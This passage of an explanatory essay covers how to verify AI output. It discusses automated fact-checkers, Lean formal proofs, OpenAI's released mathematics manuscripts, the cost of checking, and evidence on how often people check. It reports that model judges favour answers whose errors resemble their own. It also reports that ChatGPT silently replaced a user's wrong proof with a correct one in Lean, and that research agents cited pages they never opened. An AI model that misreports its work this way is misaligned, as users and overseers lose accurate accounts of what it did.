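- They normally used a different procedure from Weber's to pick out signals. When they tried his on their own data, they still found no waves.
- They put pulses of known energy into their detectors and recovered them with their own procedure. Weber's procedure missed such pulses, whether he or his critics used it.
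- Weber admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors. He had also reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

Franklin has the stronger argument, because none of these reasons depends on whether gravity waves exist. A procedure that finds simultaneous signals in recordings made four hours apart is finding something that isn't there. Collins is right that a detector that responds to a pulse might still miss a wave. But failing to find the pulse is much harder to excuse, because Weber's defenders would have had to claim that his procedure could find waves nobody else had seen while missing a pulse everybody knew was there.

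Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with instruments far more sensitive than Weber's. Weber was right that the waves exist, but he had not detected them.

### Planting errors for the checker to find

A good checker passes true claims and flags false ones, but people want a checker because they don't already know which claims are true. Someone who trusts an answer because the checker passed it, and trusts the checker because its verdicts agree with the answers, is reasoning in the circle Collins described. If two models shared a misconception, each would keep passing the other's resulting mistakes indefinitely.

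Planting known errors, as was done with the critics, may offer a way out of the regress. A user can take a text whose claims are already verified, change 20 of them, for instance by replacing Vienna with Graz, and give it to the checker. If the checker finds 14 of the 20, its miss rate is about 30%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The user can estimate the false alarm rate from how often the checker flags the unchanged claims.

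Experimenters should not tell the checker how many errors to expect, since a model may then report errors that aren't there. In 2010 a few members of LIGO, the project that later detected gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to its data to test whether their colleagues would find it, and they did.

Collins's objection applies to planted errors too. A planted "Graz" may contradict a later sentence that mentions the University of Vienna, whereas a model's own inventions usually fit their surroundings. Finding planted errors is therefore only moderate evidence that a checker will find real ones, but missing them is good evidence that it will miss real ones as well. Errors that people have already caught in the same model's earlier answers make a better test.

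### How automated fact-checkers work

Two research projects established the usual design. Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to check biographies against Wikipedia. In 2024 Wei, Yang and colleagues presented SAFE, which uses Google Search instead. A checker of this kind works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims, so "She studied in Vienna and moved to Graz in 1931" becomes two.
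2. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, replacing "she" with the chemist's name.
3. A program searches for passages about the claim. In SAFE, the model writes the search queries and can send further ones after reading the results.
4. The model judges whether the passages support the claim. The score of the text is the share of its claims that they support.

Each step can go wrong. If two chemists share a name, a biography that mixes their lives can get a perfect score, because every claim is true of one of them. The checker may also mark an obscure but true claim as unsupported because the search found nothing.

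The overall score can also be right when many of the verdicts are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker flags 31 of them along with 19 true ones. It correctly reports that 5% of the claims are false, although 19 of its 50 flags are mistakes. FActScore's automatic scores came within about two percentage points of human ones, which makes them useful for comparing models but less useful for deciding whether to believe a particular flag.

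### How checkers compare with people

SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. The raters were crowd workers, so this doesn't show that SAFE is more accurate than an expert. If the sample was typical, SAFE was wrong in 24% of the disagreements, or on about 7% of all claims, plus any on which it and the raters made the same mistake.

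In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 medical test, GPT-4.1 judged whether chatbots' answers met criteria that doctors had written. It agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. The criteria must have helped a good deal, because it takes less medical knowledge to see whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance than to decide whether it should.

Models also tend to prefer their own answers, though a strong model's answers may in fact be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this using tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models' preference for their own answers was often justified, but judges still tended to favour their own answers when these were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to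 models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for differences in accuracy. This would be expected if judges partly work by answering the question themselves, since they would then accept any error they would have made too.

Research mathematics is a harder test, because a single wrong step can ruin a long proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several cases in which OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, found errors that other checks had missed:

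- OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had overlooked these mistakes and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived revision.
- GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof for a mathematician named Tang, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro had repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke it.
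- An early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem more than 55 years old, passed twelve rounds of checks by two Claude models and by Codex running GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify found an error in it.

If each of the twelve rounds had an independent 20% chance of noticing the error, at least one would have noticed it 93% of the time. None did, so perhaps the chance was much lower, or perhaps the rounds tended to miss the same things. OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so the way it organised the check may have mattered more than the model. But these examples are successes, so they can't show how often OSVerify misses an error or reports one that isn't there.

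### A checker applied to text with few errors

Suppose a text contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. A checker misses 30% of the false claims and flags 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flagged claims (27%) are false. The checker isn't especially bad, but because true claims far outnumber false ones, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more flags than the real errors do. Deleting every flagged claim would remove nearly three true claims for each false one. Of the claims that passed, 98.3% are true, compared with 95% of all the claims before checking.

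Someone who simply counted the flags would conclude that 13% of the text is false. If the checker's error rates are known, a formula corrects this:

share false = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

With these numbers, the formula gives (0.13 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.30 − 0.10), or 5%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the rates. If the false-alarm rate on this text is really 8%, the checker will flag 111 claims, and someone who still uses 10% in the formula will get 1.8%.

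The rates also depend on which model wrote the text. If that model is closely related to the checker and the miss rate rises to 60%, 30 false claims pass instead of 15. The likelihood ratio for passing falls from 3 to 1.5, and confidence in a claim that passed is 96.6%, barely higher than before the check. A miss rate measured on one model's errors therefore can't be assumed to hold for another's.

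### Chains that end outside the models

Using models to check AI output is a problem when every verdict depends on the judgement of a model that may share the error. A model can safely search, translate or make suggestions if the last step would reject a false claim regardless of any model's judgement. Several kinds of check can serve as that last step.

A database lookup can settle whether a court decided a particular case. A model may write the search query, but the court's records don't depend on the model. If the database has picked up entries that models invented, the lookup is again checking model output against model output.

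Running a program can show what it does on given inputs. To check a model's claim that its program sorts lists, anyone can run the program on a thousand random lists and use a few lines of ordinary code to compare each number with the next. This kind of check can fail if the same model also writes the test. If the model wrongly treats "within 30 days" in a contract as meaning working days, it may build that mistake into both the program and the test, which will then pass.

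A formal proof can settle whether a mathematical statement follows from the accepted axioms. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the statement and its proof are code, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step obeys the rules of logic. The check is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician or from a model that guessed a million times. The user must still check that the code adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof. The kernel could have a bug, but people can also check the proof with a separately written kernel.

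The last step matters most when a model makes many attempts. Suppose a model tries 4,000 open problems, solves 300, and writes a wrong proof for each of the others. A model checker that passes 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones would pass 285 correct proofs and 185 wrong ones, so only 61% of the proofs it passed would be right. If Lean does the final check, no wrong proof passes, provided that the formal statements are right.

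### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems and passed the proofs back and forth between that model and ChatGPT to verify them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. In August, it released ten more results with formal proofs in Lean, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

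On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean proofs for "many" of them, with more to follow. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried roughly 4,000 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), quotes part of the prompt, which told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". Such an instruction gives the model less reason to report failure, which makes the final check more important.

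OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, and OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

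According to Mowshowitz, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs. By itself this is weak evidence for Lean, because there was only one underlying error and about 58% of the main results lacked a Lean proof, so a random error would probably have been in one of those anyway. A better reason to trust the formalized results is that Lean's kernel rejects a proof with a wrong sign.

Anyone can repeat Lean's check without trusting OpenAI. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of the Lean projects to study how machine-written proofs are built, and compiling a proof makes Lean check it again. Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Lean's main library. So a proof can be correct and still contain many unhelpful steps.

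People have to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the results that mathematicians had confirmed by late November.

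Asking another model to check a model's claims mostly leads back to the regress. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and being told that at least one of the high-profile results was "a serious hallucination". That could be correct, but before 2026 nearly every claimed solution of a famous problem was wrong, so a model trained on older text might give the same verdict on a valid proof. A reader can't tell how much to trust the verdict without knowing how often the model rejects correct proofs.

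### What Lean leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. If a mistake makes the statement's conditions contradictory, for instance by requiring a number to be both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

Such slips are common even among careful people. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. The team then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes, and reviewed what the models found. Eleven of the 50 translations (22%) contained a mistake. In seven other cases, the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a larger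 collection with 3,604 statements, had received 511 corrections of this kind by 2 October.

The models were useful checkers here because people could confirm each reported mistake by comparing two short statements. For the same reason, a reader of a formalized result needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, rather than follow the whole proof, though the statement and definitions can be long in advanced mathematics.

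The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this fact, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct one without saying so, and Lean accepted the result even though the proof the user had submitted was wrong.

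They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which the company had announced with a Lean proof in September. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves less. Another estimate has a different bound and argument in the Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen still thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

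A reader who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true can rely on Lean if its formal statement is right. But Lean checked a weaker estimate than the four-derivative one, so its check doesn't support using the four-derivative estimate in another proof. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation in general is harder than any problem a computer can solve, which rules out a program that always gets it right. A person can still compare one estimate with another, as they did.

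A formal statement may match the written claim and still not be the result that people think it is. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of nuclear forces, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, and presented it as part of another million-dollar prize problem. A group of physicists later released the Lean code and assessments of it. According to the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, these assessments mainly checked that the code agreed with the written claims. An earlier post on the same blog, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official problem expressly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless the proof also establishes further properties such as a mass gap (a minimum energy for the theory's particles). The blog is openly hostile to OpenAI, but readers can check its objection by comparing the Lean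 theorem with the official description of the prize problem.

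## Studies of what checking costs

Lean checks formal proofs automatically, but checking most language model claims well takes a person's time. Whether anyone does it depends on how much time it takes and what they could lose by not checking.

### Why generating and checking cost different amounts

A model can write "the study found no benefit" in about a second, and would take about as long to write most other claims of that length. The time needed to check a claim depends on what it is about. A reader can see in ten seconds whether the study's identifier leads to a real paper, but may need an hour to see whether the paper supports the sentence. Finding out whether the paper is right could mean repeating the experiment, which might take a year.

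Checking an answer can take less work than producing it. For example, multiplying the proposed factors of a large number is easier than finding them. A programmer may need days to repair a fault, but an existing test can confirm the repair in seconds.

Checking a summary for omissions can take much longer than generating it, because the checker has to read the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4 summarised a simulated patient record in a median of 16 seconds, while clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read one, about 27 times as long.

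### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth running when

chance the claim is false × chance the check catches it × loss if it stands > cost of checking

Suppose someone asks a model where a chemist studied, so they can tell a friend, and a pharmacist asks a model for the highest safe dose of a drug for a child. If we put invented but plausible figures into the rule, it gives opposite results for the two answers.

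| | Chemist's university | Child's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the claim is false | 20% | 1% |
| Chance the check catches it | 95% | 95% |
| Loss if it stands | $1 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected benefit of checking | $0.19 | $9,500 |
| Cost of checking | $1.50 | $5 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

The claim about the chemist is 20 times as likely to be false as the one about the dose, but the loss from a wrong dose is a million times as large. The pharmacist could skip the check only if the model got fewer than one in 190,000 such answers wrong. She would need about 570,000 right answers in a row to establish that at 95% confidence, so no practical test of the model can replace looking up the dose.

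The best check also depends on how much an error would cost. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being false. Repeating the question costs $0.50 and catches 40% of false claims, while looking the claim up costs $5 and catches 95%. If an error would cost $20, repeating the question brings an average net gain of $1.10, while looking the claim up brings an average net loss of $1.20. If an error would cost $100, looking the claim up is better, with an average net gain of $14 compared with $7.50 for repeating the question. These figures omit the expense of sorting out false alarms, which reduces the gain from a check that often rejects true claims.

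### Checking only some of the claims

Suppose a text contains 40 claims, three of them false, and a reader checks ten at random. If each check is reliable, the chance of missing all three false claims is

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 ≈ 41%

The reader therefore finds at least one with a probability of 59%.

| Claims checked out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one of three false ones |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34% |
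| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 30 | 99% |

Finding one false claim doesn't remove the others. On average, checking ten of 40 claims finds only 0.75 of the three false ones. A partial check is more useful for deciding whether to check everything. A reader who checks the other 30 claims only if the first ten contain an error will remove all three false claims 59% of the time, and will check only a quarter of the claims in a text without errors.

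If ten claims chosen at random from 40 all turn out to be true, that gives little reassurance about the other 30. If nine of the 40 were false, a random sample of ten would still miss all nine about 5% of the time.

### Code review at one company

Software companies record who checks what, so they are a good place to study what happens when generating work takes less effort. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before the changes are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

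Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers also compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change among colleagues whose use hadn't changed. In the strictest version of this comparison, AI use accounted for an increase to about 1.5 times the earlier output.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Review changed in several ways:

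| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. If the shares and the total refer to the same months, the company ended up with about as many pull requests without human review as it previously had in total.

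Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. One explanation is that much of the earlier human review had caught little. Another is that these measures miss errors that only a careful reader would notice, and fewer people were reading carefully. The researchers say they can't rule out hidden defects. They also had no comparison group for the changes in review, so something other than AI may have contributed to them.

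Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

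### Measured checking times

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) timed 162 people as they judged whether an AI's answers about three science articles were right. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw another AI's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong. The researchers excluded people who barely opened this material, so the times are for people who did look at it. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages.

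| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Minutes of checking per wrong answer caught | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

The AI explanation made each judgement faster, but people caught so few errors with it that each error caught took as much time as with the full article. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people with the explanation rejected hardly any right answers. Speed and overall accuracy alone would not have shown how few errors people caught. The participants weren't experts, and the model was instructed to justify each answer, so a more critical explanation might work better.

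Medicine has the most measurements from working life, because doctors now use AI to draft their notes:

- In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, which covered 68 orthopaedic patients, writing a note took 81 seconds on average and editing an AI draft took 55.
- *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared AI-assisted and ordinary notes by the same 164 emergency clinicians. Editing took a median of 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without, which was not a significant difference.
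- For 17 clinicians in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, the time spent reviewing records fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds after they received AI summaries. There was no control group.

These figures measure how long doctors spend, which may be less than a proper check requires. A doctor who signs a draft without reading it has an editing time of zero. According to the review *For the record*, few studies measure editing work, though in simulations it averaged 4.5 minutes per note. Human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so skipping it to save time could be dangerous. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong.

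Other published times are estimates. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that the software wrote each of 248 notes in about ten seconds, and calculates from an average reading speed that reading them all would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), a lecturer needed, by their own estimate, about 30 minutes a week to produce AI study materials for a university course, most of it for checking.

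### Whether checking cancels the time saved

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that lawyers have to verify what AI gives them, and that checking often uses up most of the time AI saves. Above the Law, a legal news site, illustrates the argument with a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours. A model does it quickly, but checking the 25 cases it cites could take eight hours or more.

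The time saved in this example depends on how long each case takes to check. At 24 minutes per case, checking uses up all ten hours, while at five minutes it takes about two hours and saves nearly eight. Neither time was measured, and measured checking times for lawyers and journalists seem to be lacking. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* objects that Yuvaraj has no new empirical evidence, and that lawyers can save time on parts of a case even if AI is no help with legal research. Dorf on Law's *AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (2026) argues the other way, that a full account must also include the time people spend learning the software and earning the money to pay for it.

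A lawyer has to read the cases whether or not she uses AI. AI therefore saves her only the searching and drafting, which is a small saving when reading is most of the work. A doctor may save time with a draft note because doctors can compare it with their memory of the visit, whereas a lawyer may never have seen the cases.

The medical evidence suggests that checking AI output usually takes less time than the AI saves. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that included reviewing and editing time, and found that AI still reduced documentation time (pooled effect −0.72, 95% interval −0.99 to −0.45). But the results varied widely between studies, and their pattern suggests that some unfavourable results may be missing.

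People's impressions of the time saved can also be wrong, so they can't replace a measurement. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, AI summaries didn't significantly shorten the time doctors needed to answer questions about a patient's record, yet 87.5% of the doctors said the summaries would improve speed. They may have been thinking of busier situations than the test.

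### How often people open the sources

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page contained one of Google's AI summaries, people clicked on a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, so a lack of sources doesn't explain the low rate. People also clicked on ordinary results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one).

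The 1% figure isn't proof that people check too little. Many searches are about trivial things, which aren't worth checking under the decision rule, and some people may have verified an answer elsewhere. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so the pages may differ from what people saw.

Even people who have to judge accuracy rarely open the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. The study is small, and the students lost nothing if they were wrong.

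AI systems that write research reports often don't open their sources either. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Luna and Sol opened 9 to 30% of the pages they cited, depending on the model and the dataset. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened at most 3.5%. They worked mainly from the extracts in the search results. These may omit an important qualification, which may go unnoticed unless the user opens the page.

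Surveys give a more flattering picture:

- In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of participants said that they always verify a model's output, 51% that they do so selectively and 11% that they never do.
- Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports a British survey for online publishers in which one in four ChatGPT users said that they click through to links.
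- F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a security company's survey of 1,500 users, found that 35.5% rarely or never check answers that sound confident.
- Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of people in 27 countries and territories say they always or often click through from chatbots to news sources. Only 9% use chatbots for news at all, so this is nearly half of the users. According to The Decoder, 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts.

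The surveys and the browsing records cover different people and products, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. But people may misremember how often they check, or may want to appear careful, so the records are better evidence of what they do.

### Warnings and displayed confidence

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on telling people that a model can be wrong and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not affect whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better, perhaps because it tells people which answers to check. Cited sources also seemed to help by making answers easier to check. However, most of the experiments measured whether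 people relied on an answer, and few measured whether they checked it.

Showing the model's confidence can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people a model's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no confidence information, while others saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word.

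Participants who saw the uncertainty for each step did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. Those who saw it for each word agreed with the model more often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The three displays also used different calculations and designs, so the level of detail may not be the only reason participants behaved differently.

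### Who pays when the writer skips the check

A writer who skips a five-minute check may leave it to every reader. If 200 readers each do the check, they spend almost 17 hours in total. If none do, they all bear the consequences of any error, much as readers do when invented references pass peer review.

Under the decision rule, a check can therefore be worthwhile for the readers but not for the writer. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being false, a $5 check would catch 95% of errors, and an error would cost all readers together $1,000. The check has an expected benefit of $47.50, well above its $5 cost. But if the writer would bear only $50 of the loss, the expected benefit to the writer is about $2.40, which is less than the check costs.

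At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official target counted merged pull requests, so authors got credit for their output while reviewers did the extra work. Holding writers and organisations liable gives them a reason to check. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for invented citations, and Blanchard and colleagues describe a tribunal holding Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. In F-Secure's survey, 89.5% of users felt that they had to do the checking.

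Checking usually takes the least time when someone does it once, before many people read the text. The lecturer in *Verified, not generated* spent an estimated 2.5 hours checking over five weeks, or 1.8 minutes per student. With 300 students, the same work would have taken half a minute per student.

### Better tools and selective checking

Better tools can make checking faster and easier without leaving the decision to another model. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, showing people three passages instead of the whole article cut the time per correct judgement by 28%. *HANSEL* (2026) presents a tool that shows interactive evidence for answers from AI systems that browse the web. With the tool, users reached correct verdicts faster and with less effort. But when an answer summarised several parts of an article, Irons and colleagues' participants tended to do best with the full text, so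 tools that show excerpts may save the least time on the hardest claims.

Checking only some claims saves time, but it works only if people choose well. Many check the answers that look odd, which is a poor guide when invented claims read as smoothly as true ones. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* came closer to the decision rule by checking more often when an error would matter more. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

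For a text with 40 claims that take ten minutes each to check, a full check takes 6 hours 40 minutes. A reader could instead check the four claims with the most at stake and a random ten of the other 36, which takes 2 hours 20 minutes. If three of those 36 are false, the random sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. A reader who finds a false claim in the sample should check the remaining 26. Otherwise, the reader can leave them unchecked, but only if an error in them would do little harm.
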